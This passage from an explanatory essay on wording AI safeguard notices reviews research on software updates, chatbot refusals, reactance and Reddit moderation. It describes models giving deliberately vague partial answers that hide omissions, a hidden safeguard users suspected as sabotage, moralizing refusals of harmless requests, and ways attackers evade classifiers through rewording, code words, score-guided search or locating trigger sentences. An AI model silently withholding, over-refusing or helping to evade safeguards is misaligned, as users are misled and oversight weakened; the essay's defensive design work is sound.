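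Many of the stories were about iTunes 11, which had rearranged Apple's music program. One woman could no longer manage her old iPod after an update, so she refused all later ones. Another person skipped an update after reading other people's complaints. None of the students mentioned security in connection with iTunes, although Apple had fixed 163 vulnerabilities in version 10.7. People who stayed on an old version to keep a familiar layout could miss fixes like these.

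Vaniea and colleagues suggest separating security updates from other changes, but warn that this will help only if users can tell the two apart. The interviews are good evidence of how people reason, but 37 students' memories of past updates can't show how common the behavior is.

ChatGPT subscribers may have reacted similarly in 2025, when OpenAI introduced safety routing soon after its unpopular switch to GPT-5. A company that has just made an unpopular change to its product's personality or price should expect users to be more suspicious of its next safeguard.

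In *Tales of Software Updates*, Vaniea and Rashidi surveyed 307 people about good and bad experiences with software updates. They recommended telling people more before an update, such as how long the installation will take. Maynard and Khomh surveyed 52 people about updates to internet-connected devices. Respondents cared about security but complained of slowdowns, changed interfaces and updates that took too long.

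Two laboratory studies examine how people learn to put off updates. In *Update now or later?*, participants doing simulated work could pay a high price to update immediately or wait for a free update and risk a rare but large loss. *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, by Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, reports three experiments. In two of them, people operated a simulated system for 20 periods of 10 trials each. An update cost 10 points, or sometimes nothing, and removed the risk of a security failure that cost 100 points.

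With these stakes, a 10-point update is worth installing if the chance of a failure is above 10%. If the chance is 20% in each period, skipping the update loses 20 points on average, twice as many as installing it. But someone who always skips it will see no failure in four periods out of five, so skipping will usually seem to have been the right choice.

Better information may persuade more people to install updates. In a survey by Tamanna and colleagues, Windows users said they were significantly more willing to update after seeing the vulnerabilities involved and a score for the risk of delay. These answers may overstate what people would do, because participants who have just read about a danger may give the answer they think the researchers want, and agreeing to an update in a survey doesn't interrupt their work as installing one can.

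### When ignoring security advice is rational

People who skip updates aren't necessarily careless or badly informed. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users are often right to ignore security advice because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents.

Herley gives an example in which an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours cleaning up. Averaged over all users, that is 0.1 hours a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow would use more time than it saves, even if it worked perfectly. Experts tend to miss this because they think about the victims, while every user has to follow the advice.

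Herley makes a similar point about browser warnings about invalid website security certificates. Nearly all of these warnings were false alarms, so people who learned to click past them were behaving sensibly. Users who see an AI product's safeguard act mostly on harmless requests could likewise learn to ignore its notices.

Herley's argument depends on averages, so it is weaker where the harm is rare but enormous. Avoiding the loss of one's savings or medical records may be worth much more effort than the average suggests. Herley also counts mainly users' own losses, which makes the argument harder to apply to AI safeguards.

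### Where the comparison with AI fails

A patch usually protects the person who puts up with its drawbacks. The Meltdown patch slowed some laptops but made their owners less likely to have their passwords stolen, and the update that slowed some iPhones reduced sudden shutdowns. Patches also protect other people, since criminals can use an infected computer to attack them, but the owner gets a good share of the benefit.

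An AI misuse safeguard mostly protects people other than the user. For every million sessions, the hypothetical classifier described earlier flags about 10,000 harmless ones to catch about 10 dangerous ones. If each false positive wastes five minutes, users lose about 833 hours in total, or about 83 hours for each dangerous session caught. That could easily be worth it to prevent an attack on a hospital, but a novelist who loses five minutes over a question about poisons gets almost nothing in return. By Herley's reasoning, it would be rational for the novelist to get around the safeguard, even though it is good for society.

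This limits what AI companies can borrow from research on updates. Showing people the risk to their own computers may persuade them to install a patch, but an AI company usually has to ask users to accept a restriction that protects strangers, and it should say so plainly. Telling the novelist that a safeguard against chemical weapons is there "for your safety" would be misleading.

OpenAI's routing of distressed users is an exception because it is meant to protect the person it inconveniences. OpenAI could honestly explain it as being in the user's own interest, at least to people who are actually in distress.

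Companies also can't let users turn off a misuse safeguard, because attackers would be the first to do it. Server administrators could leave the Meltdown protection off, and iPhone owners could turn off the slowdown, because they bore most of the risk themselves. Users who dislike a misuse safeguard can still reword their requests or switch to another company, but studies of people who postpone updates don't show how often they will.

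Vetted access to Mythos is the closest equivalent to Apple's setting, but an iPhone owner could change the setting in a few seconds, while a biologist has to apply and wait for an answer.

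## How to word the reason for a refusal

A bare "I can't help with that" technically counts as disclosure, but users dislike it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways for a chatbot to turn down a request: a bare denial, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. One study tested requests beyond the chatbot's technical abilities, and another tested requests that its policies restricted. People found the bare denial the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally appreciated the diversion.

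Later experiments found much the same, but they also found that users prefer a kind of answer that conflicts with disclosure.

### Five ways to answer the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot answers. They imagined asking ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work or how to light a fire without matches, and were given a motive for each. Someone asking about vaccines might play a medical student with an assignment, or a speechwriter planning to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful.

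The researchers had GPT-4o write five responses to every question:

- A full answer.
- A direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that."
- An explained refusal, which adds a reason.
- A redirection, which declines but offers related, safer information.
- A partial answer, which stays general and leaves out anything the user could act on.

Some participants saw the chatbot hold back only when the motive was malicious, while the others saw it hold back only when the motive was benign. The table compares each response with a full answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

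| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Willingness to use it again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

The partial answer did less than half as much damage as the direct refusal on every measure. Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points and perceived transparency by about 1.5. Explained refusals and redirections scored nearly the same, except that people found explained refusals more transparent and redirections a little more helpful. A notice can easily include both a reason and a redirection.

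Zheng and colleagues' averages suggest that people with benign motives took explained refusals worse than people with malicious ones, rating their satisfaction about 0.6 points lower. The two groups were about equally satisfied with partial answers. These averages can be recovered by adding together the coefficients in the study's regression. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the same regression that people with malicious motives took refusals worse, but it can't separate the effects of the motive, the response and whether the refusal was a mistake, because the first two determine the third. Nearly everyone who gets a safeguard notice is innocent, so companies should plan for the lower ratings.

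These effects probably wouldn't be the same size with real safeguards. Another of the questions was about the benefits of a balanced diet, and a chatbot looks absurd refusing to list them, so participants may have judged refusals more harshly than they would for a borderline request. Partial answers were also easier to accept because participants didn't need the information. A general paragraph about vaccines might satisfy someone playing a medical student, but a real student with an exam the next day would soon notice the gaps.

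### The best-liked answer hides what it leaves out

Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that appears cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and includes no statement that the chatbot is refusing. They write that such an answer creates "an illusion of compliance". Fable 5's hidden safeguard worked in much the same way. Claude's constitution prohibits the model from answering this way under its rule against deceptive sandbagging.

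Participants could tell that something was missing, since they rated partial answers 1.34 points lower than full ones for complying with the request. But they had no way to know that the omission was deliberate. They rated the chatbot as slightly more transparent about what it chose to disclose when it gave a partial answer than when it refused and gave its reason. Among people with a benign motive, the difference was about half a point. A company could therefore raise its transparency scores by withholding information without telling users.

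Satisfaction scores have a similar problem when people rate an answer on the spot, before they have had to rely on it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 interactions with an AI system. The system gave both correct and false answers, and for most groups it also declined some questions. People were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

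These ratings can also affect how developers train models. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which score answers during training, and found that they often ranked partial answers last. The researchers see this as a gap between training and what users want. But developers who closed that gap using the study's definition would teach models to withhold information without saying so.

### Whether an openly partial answer would do as well

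A chatbot that can answer only part of a question should give that part and say that the answer is partial. For example, it could explain in general terms how a vaccine trains the immune system, then add, "I've left out how labs grow the virus, because that could help someone make a weapon."

Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. Their redirection comes closest, and it lowered satisfaction almost twice as much as the partial answer did. But the partial answer stayed on the topic of the question while the redirection moved to a related one, so the difference could come from the admission, the less relevant help, or both.

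*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from almost 50,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one or call a tie. Refusals on ethical grounds beat normal answers only 4% of the time, while answers that stated an ethical concern but still attempted the task beat them 27% of the time. One such answer discouraged gambling, then supplied the betting formulas the user had asked for. After accounting for the models and answer length, refusing lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and stating a concern while attempting the task lowered it by about 7.

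So people will tolerate a disclaimer if they still get help. But the gambling answer withheld nothing, and admitting that something is missing may annoy people more than a disclaimer does. The category is also hard to measure. Pasch sorted the responses with an automated classifier, and only about 100 of the 3,500 hand-labeled examples fell into this category.

An inexpensive experiment could settle the question. Researchers would show all participants the same partial answer, add a sentence disclosing the omission for a random half, and ask for ratings. They would then tell both groups exactly what the chatbot had left out and ask for ratings again. The answer with the disclosure would probably score a little lower than the one without it the first time, and higher the second. Even if it scored no better, users would know to look elsewhere for the missing part.

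### Refusals that judge the user

People dislike refusals more when the reason is moral. In Pasch's data, refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live prices, won 13% of the time against normal answers, about three times as often as ethical refusals. A company that presented a safeguard as a technical limitation to make the refusal more acceptable would be lying, and a user who saw another model answer the same question would have good reason to suspect it.

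When recent models refuse, they mostly give moral reasons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts. The models refused 77% of the time, giving an ethical or legal reason in 70% of refusals, no reason in 23% and the company's rules in 6%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologized in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) describes chatbot refusals that open with an apology and then moralize. Newer models seem to moralize without apologizing first.

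Even expressions of concern can be insulting. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, one model told them to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. That may be sensible advice for a person with a violent plan, but a crime writer would take it as an accusation. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude toward suicide and self-harm, yet about 40% of refusals on those subjects described the request as wrong.

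Li and colleagues studied the wording of refusals but didn't ask readers how they felt about it. Most of their prompts were plainly harmful, so a moral objection was often fair. The same tone would be much harder to justify when a biology classifier refuses a request, because the classifier stops many people who have asked nothing wrong.

Their coding scheme doesn't count a refusal as taking a negative stance if it merely names a type of content that the model won't provide. This distinction is useful for writing notices. "This question is about virology" names a category, while "this request is dangerous" judges the request and, by implication, the person who made it.

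### Reactance

Psychological reactance is the urge to resist something that seems to threaten one's freedom. A person told not to press a button may want to press it more. Reactance theory predicts that a refusal worded as a command will make users angrier and more determined to get around it.

*Message effects on psychological reactance*, a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found that forceful language was associated with more reactance (a correlation of 0.20) and more anger (0.21) than milder language. These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.20 means that wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in reactance between people.

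*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compared direct and polite replies from chatbots. In the study, 158 people imagined a plan, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure, and told a chatbot about it. The direct version replied along the lines of "You should not eat a large pizza", while the polite one asked whether they had considered something lighter. Politeness reduced the perceived threat to freedom from 2.75 to 2.00 on a seven-point scale and anger from 2.45 to 1.73. It also made the advice more persuasive, though some people found it boring.

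This only partly applies to safeguards, because people can ignore advice but not a classifier's block. "Perhaps you might consider asking something else?" would sound false in a notice about a mandatory block. Politeness also may not stop people from trying again. Cox and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who softened a refusal to a friend seemed polite but didn't necessarily deter the friend from asking again.

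Mentioning the freedom that users still have is more promising. In another study that Cox and colleagues cite, adding "but you are free" to a direct request made it seem less threatening than either a direct or a polite request, and more people complied. A safeguard notice can do the same by listing real choices, such as continuing with the weaker model, editing the question or applying for wider access. The notice should also leave out commands such as "Do not ask this again," which serve no purpose when the classifier has already blocked the request.

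### Procedural justice and the right amount of explanation

People often accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. Psychologists call this procedural justice. This suggests that a notice should explain how the company makes the decision as well as what it decided.

Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), tested the idea on 103 students in an online course who had graded one another's essays. A program adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly varied how much the students learned about the adjustment, then measured their trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counted as disappointing if it was more than two points below the grade the student had given their own essay.

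| What students saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after an expected grade |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the program adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of that, plus each classmate's original grade and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

A short explanation restored much of the trust that disappointed students had lost, but adding the individual grades erased that gain. Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers may have confused students, who said they understood the system less well, or drawn their attention away from the fair procedure and back to the unwelcome result.

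The study had only about 17 students in each cell of the table on average, so the exact figures are unreliable. The gap closed in the middle row partly because trust was lower among the students who got the grade they expected, which may be chance. The study also measured attitudes, whereas researchers studying Reddit have tracked what people did after moderators explained a removal.

The middle explanation included the term "expectation maximization algorithm", so it wasn't especially simple. But students also learned from it that the adjustment corrected for harsh graders, and Kizilcec thinks people may need to hear that a procedure is fair before an explanation helps. A company could do this in a safeguard notice by telling users that it checks everyone's requests in the same way.

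The individual grades resemble a classifier's score. If a notice read "Risk score 0.83, limit 0.80", a user would probably argue about the 0.03 difference instead of considering whether the check was reasonable.

### How much detail is safe

Attackers read notices too, so a company has to explain a block without teaching them how to avoid it. It can safely name the category, the rule and the next step. For example, it could tell a user that their biology question was classified as virology, that Fable passes virology questions to Opus, and that they can apply for research access. An attacker learns almost nothing from this, because they already know what they asked about. EU law requires social media platforms to give similar information in their moderation notices, including the ground for a decision and how to contest it.

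A refusal notice should not include the request's risk score. Someone whose request keeps getting blocked learns little from each attempt except that it failed. If every notice included the score, an automated attack could keep each change that lowered it and work steadily toward an answer. The company should also not suggest wording that would pass.

It is harder to decide whether to reveal which part of a request triggered the safeguard. Suppose a request has 16 sentences, and one of them triggers the classifier on its own. An attacker who sees only whether a request is blocked can send half the sentences, then half of the suspicious half, and find the trigger in four tries:

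16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

Highlighting the sentence would save the attacker four requests, which is very little for an automated attack. An honest user could run the same search, but it would waste their time and might add several more flags to their account. In this simple case, secrecy hurts honest users more than it hurts attackers.

Classifiers can react to a combination of sentences that are harmless on their own. Highlighting one of these sentences could mislead an honest user, while highlighting all of them would tell an attacker a lot. A good compromise is to say whether the trigger was in the user's message, an attached file, a web page or the stored memory. For example, a programmer whose agent stopped after reading a test file could then remove the file without learning anything about the classifier's limits.

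The stated reason also has to be true. When a separate classifier blocks a request, the model that answers next may receive only the category of the blocked request, or no information about the block. If the company let that model write the explanation, the model could generate a plausible but false reason. Fixed text for each category is more reliable, though duller.

### One biology message in three versions

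A pharmacy student asks Fable how manufacturers weaken the measles virus for a vaccine. A classifier flags the question as virology, and Opus answers it. The notice could be vague:

> We've switched models to give you the best experience.

It could be accusing:

> We flagged your request because it seeks dangerous biological information. Helping people create weapons is wrong, and you must not ask for this again. If you are thinking about harming others, please talk to a professional.

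Or it could be useful:

> Opus wrote this answer because your question seems to be about virology. We send most virology questions to Opus, which is less capable than Fable, because detailed answers could help someone make a biological weapon. We check everyone's questions this way, and most people who see this message have done nothing wrong. You can continue with Opus, ask Fable something else, or apply for research access. If your question isn't about virology, you can report the mistake.

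The vague message shows that the model changed but gives a misleading reason, so the student could easily assume that Opus was the better choice for the question. It also has the main weakness of the bare refusals that people disliked in the experiments by Wester and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, because it doesn't explain what happened or offer a next step.

The accusing message gives a reason, and it might score better than the vague one in a survey. But its command is the kind of language that the reactance studies associate with anger, and its moral judgment resembles the ethical refusals that did badly in Pasch's data. Its last sentence also implies that a pharmacy student is a potential murderer.

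The useful message opens by naming the model and the category. Zheng and colleagues' results support giving a reason, and Pasch found that ethical refusals did slightly better when their wording was closer to the user's prompt. Longer refusals also did better, although they may have contained more help. The sentence saying that everyone is checked describes the procedure, as Kizilcec's middle explanation did, and the message leaves out the score. It ends with choices because of the research on reactance and because people prefer being diverted to being simply denied.

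The statement that most people who see the message have done nothing wrong is based on how rare dangerous requests are. No experiment supports it, so a company should check its own figures before including it. The warning that Opus is less capable might even lower satisfaction, but the student needs it to decide whether to check the answer against a textbook.

The final sentence separates deliberate blocks from mistakes, so someone blocked for asking about a computer virus can easily tell that the block was a mistake.

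Good wording won't make users happier with a safeguard that intervenes constantly. Nahar and colleagues found that explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. The refusals they studied concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety, but a student who sees the same explanation of a safety refusal for the twelfth time in an evening is unlikely to feel better for it either.

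## Whether explanations change what users do next

The refusal experiments measured how people felt about a message and whether they said they would use the chatbot again. Content moderation researchers can check what people did, because social media posts are public and dated. Most of their work is on Reddit, where volunteer moderators write the rules for each community, called a subreddit, and remove posts that break them.

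Because some Reddit moderators explain their removals and others don't, researchers can compare users who got an explanation with users who weren't notified at all. When Jhaver, Appling and colleagues studied the site for *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Reddit didn't automatically notify users when their posts were removed, and most communities chose not to tell them. Users could still see a removed post on their own profile page, so they might not realize that it had disappeared for everyone else.

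### What happened after explained removals

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analyzed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted the removal explanations by topic and found that many taught users community norms, for example by pointing out that a title didn't match the post. Users who received explanations had lower odds of later removals, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

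The effect on how much people posted was less clear. According to *The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, a blog post about the study, an explanation sometimes discouraged people from posting again, while people whose posts were silently removed kept posting as long as they didn't notice. This is a warning for AI companies, because if Anthropic had judged Fable 5's hidden safeguard only by how much people kept using Fable, the secrecy could have looked like a success.

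Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand why it had happened, and 29% were frustrated to some degree. People who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to expect to post again. People who got no notice made up their own theories of how moderation worked, which reinforced their negative attitudes. Some of the Claude users who suspected sabotage in November 2026 may have done the same.

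The survey recorded intentions, which people may not act on. The researchers also couldn't check whether each removal was correct. Removals for obvious violations may be easier for moderators to explain, and those removals would seem fairer even without an explanation.

*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a later study that did look at behavior. Guohou Shan of Northeastern University and Liangfei Qiu of the University of Florida studied about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users broke the rules less often and their posts received more upvotes. These effects were stronger when users received an explanation or guidelines. Shan and Qiu compared these users' change with that of other users over the same period, so a sitewide fall in rule-breaking can't explain the result. But moderators might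 have removed the posts during an unusually bad week, after which the users would have improved anyway.

Other people can see an explanation too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, collected 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. They matched users who had commented in a thread where a moderator explained a removal with similar users who hadn't. The bystanders later posted and interacted more than the matched users, but the quality of their posts didn't significantly improve.

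The increase in activity is hard to interpret. The researchers couldn't see who had read an explanation, so they counted everyone who commented in the thread as a bystander. Every bystander was therefore active in June 2022, the month the explanations were given. People in the comparison group only had to have posted during the previous six months, so some might already have lost interest by June. Matching people on their earlier activity reduces this problem but may not remove it.

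### Why these comparisons can mislead

In all of these studies, moderators decided who got an explanation, and they had reasons for their choices. Suppose a photography community mostly removes posts with badly formatted titles and usually explains why. A politics community mostly removes insults and seldom explains. In this hypothetical example, explanations have no effect on anyone:

| Community | Explained removals | Unexplained removals | Users who break a rule again, with or without an explanation |
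|---|---|---|---|
| Photography | 800 | 200 | 10% |
| Politics | 200 | 800 | 30% |

- Repeat violations after an explanation: (800 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.30) ÷ 1,000 = 14%
- Repeat violations without one: (200 × 0.10 + 800 × 0.30) ÷ 1,000 = 26%

A researcher who pooled the two communities would conclude that explanations nearly halve repeat violations. Comparing users only within the same community would solve the problem in this example. That comparison would still mislead if moderators explained removals to people who seemed to have made an honest mistake but silently removed spammers' posts.

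Comparing the same people before and after a removal can also mislead, because someone who insults a stranger in a heated argument will probably be calmer the next day whether or not a moderator steps in. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with data from r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Moderators there removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018, often hours after the comments appeared. Some users kept commenting in the meantime, which showed how people behave after breaking a rule but before a moderator reacts. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the removal from the effect of the argument.

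The study found that removals reduced rule-breaking immediately afterward. A simple before-and-after comparison had also suggested other changes in behavior, but the better method gave no evidence that removals made people less toxic, more persuasive or more active.

This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, but it comes from unusually active users, since most people don't comment again within a few hours. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Moderators usually replied to a removed comment with the reason and a way to appeal, and a third removal within six months led to a temporary ban. Users may have learned the rule, or they may just have been avoiding the ban.

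### Bots, human moderators and long messages

The largest of these studies, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025, involving 9.3 million users. It identified events from the explanations moderators left, so it could compare different explanations but not test whether explaining works better than giving no explanation.

The researchers scored each user from 0 to 1 on three outcomes. Self-censorship meant an unusually steep drop in posting, resistance meant an unusually high rate of further removals, and compliance meant neither. On average, compliance was 0.045 higher after removals by bots than after removals by individual moderators, and 0.078 higher than after removals by a moderation team's shared account.

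Much of this advantage probably comes from people continuing to post rather than breaking fewer rules. Self-censorship was 0.072 lower after bot removals than after removals by individuals, and 0.085 lower than after removals by team accounts. Typical resistance was close to zero regardless of who removed the post. Under this definition, someone who kept posting and learned to evade the moderators would also count as compliant.

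Bots also had easier cases. About 55% of their removals were for account issues, such as a new account or too little karma (a score based on other users' votes), compared with about 15% for individual moderators and 18% for team accounts. A new account gets older by itself, so its owner can comply without learning anything. The mix of cases can't fully explain the bots' advantage, because it held in every category of violation. But bots may also have handled the clearest cases within each category.

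Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated removal less personally. If so, that is encouraging for AI companies, whose safeguard notices are nearly always automated. Either way, neither this study nor the one by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert gives a company much reason to have people write each notice.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether particular ways of writing an explanation worked differently depending on the moderator and the violation. Of 480 such interactions, 33 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a 5% threshold would produce about 24 apparent effects by chance. Most of the 33 involved harmful or illegal content, or formatting mistakes.

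Long, elaborate messages were associated with somewhat more resistance for account issues, and the association was nearly five times as strong for harmful content. These detailed results are less favorable than the paper's abstract, which describes elaborate explanations as reducing resistance in routine cases and backfiring in serious ones.

A narrower result supports explaining routine decisions. Messages with more logical reasoning were associated with less resistance after formatting mistakes, but with more resistance after account issues. This is plausible because a user can fix a title after reading what was wrong with it, but can't change the age of a new account. Messages that explained causes were also associated with less resistance overall. A company could reasonably conclude that a notice should briefly give the reason.

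The severity of a violation could still explain part of the pattern. A moderator may write a longer message to someone who keeps posting threats than to someone who made one bad joke, and the first person is more likely to offend again whatever the message says. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't rule this out.

### Randomized experiments

The most reliable evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign who sees a message. *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (Matias, 2019) describes one in r/science, which had about 13 million subscribers. Over roughly a month in 2016, a random selection of the community's 2,190 discussions opened with a short statement of the rules, which warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice.

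First-time commenters who saw no statement of the rules had a 52.5% chance of following them, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. Showing the statement raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased newcomers' participation by about 70%, a result that *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* cites in favor of reminding people of the rules.

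Because the statement attracted more newcomers, the experiment can't show how much seeing it changed any one person's behavior. Part of the improvement may have come from careful people who joined because they saw the discussion had rules. Participants also saw the rules before commenting, so the experiment is better evidence for announcing a restriction than for explaining one afterward.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to a safeguard notice, a Reddit feature called Post Guidance that checks a post while the user is writing it. The feature can show a message, block the post, or both. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and the feature can block a title without one and tell the user why.

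The researchers randomly assigned 97,616 people who started writing posts in 33 communities to have the feature or not, then tracked each person for 28 days. People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts but had 5.8% more posts still up after 72 hours. Removals by Reddit's automated moderator fell by about 35%. People with the feature were active in the community on 1.4% fewer days afterward, a difference small enough to be chance.

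This is good evidence that specific, timely guidance can prevent mistakes. But the feature combined blocking with explaining, so the experiment can't show how much the explanation contributed. A post can also pass an automated check without following the rule behind it, as when an author adds a question mark to a rant in r/AskReddit.

General appeals to behave well may be less effective than messages about a particular post, which give its author something definite to change. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using a simulated social media feed. The messages appeared when people entered the feed and did things like encourage empathy or remind them of social norms. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. By contrast, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research in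 which Twitter users asked to reconsider an offensive tweet posted fewer offensive tweets later.

### What carries over to AI

On Reddit, a drop in later removals is usually a good sign because most removed posts broke a rule. Srinivasan and colleagues assumed in their analysis that moderators never remove an acceptable comment. An AI company can't make that assumption because nearly everyone it flags may be innocent.

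If a company improves its notices and people then trigger fewer safeguards, the cause could be any of these:

- A nurse learns to mention the drug's medical use, and the classifier stops misreading her questions.
- A pharmacy student sends virology questions straight to another company's model.
- A biologist gives up on a harmless project.
- An attacker finds wording that the classifier misses.

The count of flagged requests would fall in all four cases, although only the nurse's case is clearly an improvement.

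A Reddit user who breaks a rule by accident can learn the rule from an explanation. When an AI product blocks a harmless question about vaccines, the user has broken no rule, so they can learn only how to rephrase the question or where else to ask it. This can save them a lot of time, which is a good enough reason to explain the block. But a company shouldn't expect the explanation to make the product safer, because these users weren't dangerous.

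The Reddit evidence applies better when AI users break a rule without realizing it. For example, a small company might train a competing model on Claude's answers without knowing that Anthropic's terms forbid it. An explanation could teach the company the rule, just as a moderator can teach a newcomer how to write a title.

The bystander research is harder to apply to AI conversations because they are private. People mostly see other users' notices in screenshots, and users are more likely to share an absurd block than a reasonable one. A company could give a more accurate picture by publishing typical examples of both.

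Moderation research also shows why a company needs to measure more than the number of flagged requests. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Instagram's ban on 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders. Users invented variants of the tags, which became more common than the originals. Counting only the banned tags would have missed these variants and made the ban look completely successful.

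An AI company could copy Post Guidance by warning people as they type that their question will go to a weaker model. Honest users would save time, but attackers could test hundreds of phrasings without submitting any of them. It would be reckless to add such warnings to a weapons classifier, though they would be sensible for a rule about, say, file formats.

AI products offer less direct evidence. The refusal experiments recorded only intentions, and Pietro Schirano had started sending Claude's work to rival models before Anthropic explained anything. The August drop in biology fallbacks came from a retrained classifier, not better notices. A company would have to follow its own users to find out whether a clearer notice changes how they comply later.

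### Outcomes worth measuring

A company could measure at least four kinds of behavior after a notice.

| Outcome | What to count | How the count could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Users who disguise a blocked request and try again | Honest users also reword requests |
| Appeals | Reports of mistaken blocks, and how many reviewers uphold | A clearer notice may increase reports by making the form easier to find |
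| Switching | Users who cancel or send much less work over the next 30 days | Some people have simply finished a project |
| Verification | Users who apply for vetted access, and how many the company approves | Qualified people may give up on a long form |

Evasion is the hardest to measure because the logs of an honest user and an attacker can look alike. Human reviewers could compare a sample of blocked requests with each user's next few attempts, without knowing which notice the user had seen. They would count it as clarification if the user added relevant context, and as evasion if the user replaced the name of a virus with a code word or split the question into innocent-looking pieces. Some evasion would still go uncounted because reviewers often couldn't tell whether the added context was true.

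More appeals can be a good sign. If a question about a computer virus triggers a biology safeguard, the user should report the mistake, and a useful notice would make that more likely. If the company deliberately blocks a question about a biological virus, a useful notice should instead lead to more applications for vetted access. The company should analyze deliberate blocks and classifier errors separately, since a single average could hide both effects.

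### A test a company could run

Suppose Anthropic wants to know whether a notice that gives the category, the reason and the user's options works better than one that says only "Opus wrote this answer." It could run the following test:

1. Before anyone triggers a safeguard, randomly assign each account to one of the two notices. Give everyone in the same organization the same notice, because colleagues compare what they see.
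2. Keep the classifier and the fallback model the same for both groups.
3. Track every account that receives a notice for 30 days, including people who leave. If the analysis covered only those who stayed, a notice that drove away the angriest users could look like the better one.
4. Publish the outcomes and the method of analysis before the test starts, and the results when it ends, whichever notice does better.

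Srinivasan and colleagues decided against a randomized experiment partly because they didn't want to disrupt a community that worked well. A test of notices is easier to justify because everyone would learn that the model had changed, and if the short notice is the one already in use, nobody would be worse off than before.

The test would need a lot of users, but a large AI company has them. Suppose 10% of people who see the short notice cancel within 30 days, and the company wants to be able to detect a drop to 9%. By the formula used earlier for Claude Code, with the same error rates, each group would need this many accounts:

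7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 13,500

That is about 27,000 accounts in total, or somewhat more because people in the same organization tend to behave alike. A 30-day test would also miss slower effects, such as the lasting wariness that leads people to skip software updates after a bad one.

Even a test this large couldn't show whether the longer notice helps attackers. If one flagged account in 1,000 is dangerous, the 27,000 accounts would include only about 27 dangerous ones, about half of them in each group. The longer notice could help every attacker in its group get past the safeguard without visibly changing the averages. To detect this, the company would need to run a second experiment in which it hires security testers, randomly gives each of them one of the two notices, and counts how many attempts they need to get a prohibited answer. If the testers needed about the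 same number with either notice, the extra explanation would probably be safe.

The company would also have to choose its measure of success carefully. Zhou and colleagues warn that platforms could use findings like theirs to write messages that keep people on the site instead of helping them follow the rules. An AI company that looked only at cancellations might choose "We've switched models to give you the best experience," because people who don't realize they are getting a weaker model have less reason to leave. To prevent this, it could ask a sample of users in each group which model had answered them and why, and reject any notice that misled most of them.

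## Transparency reports, statements of reasons and appeals

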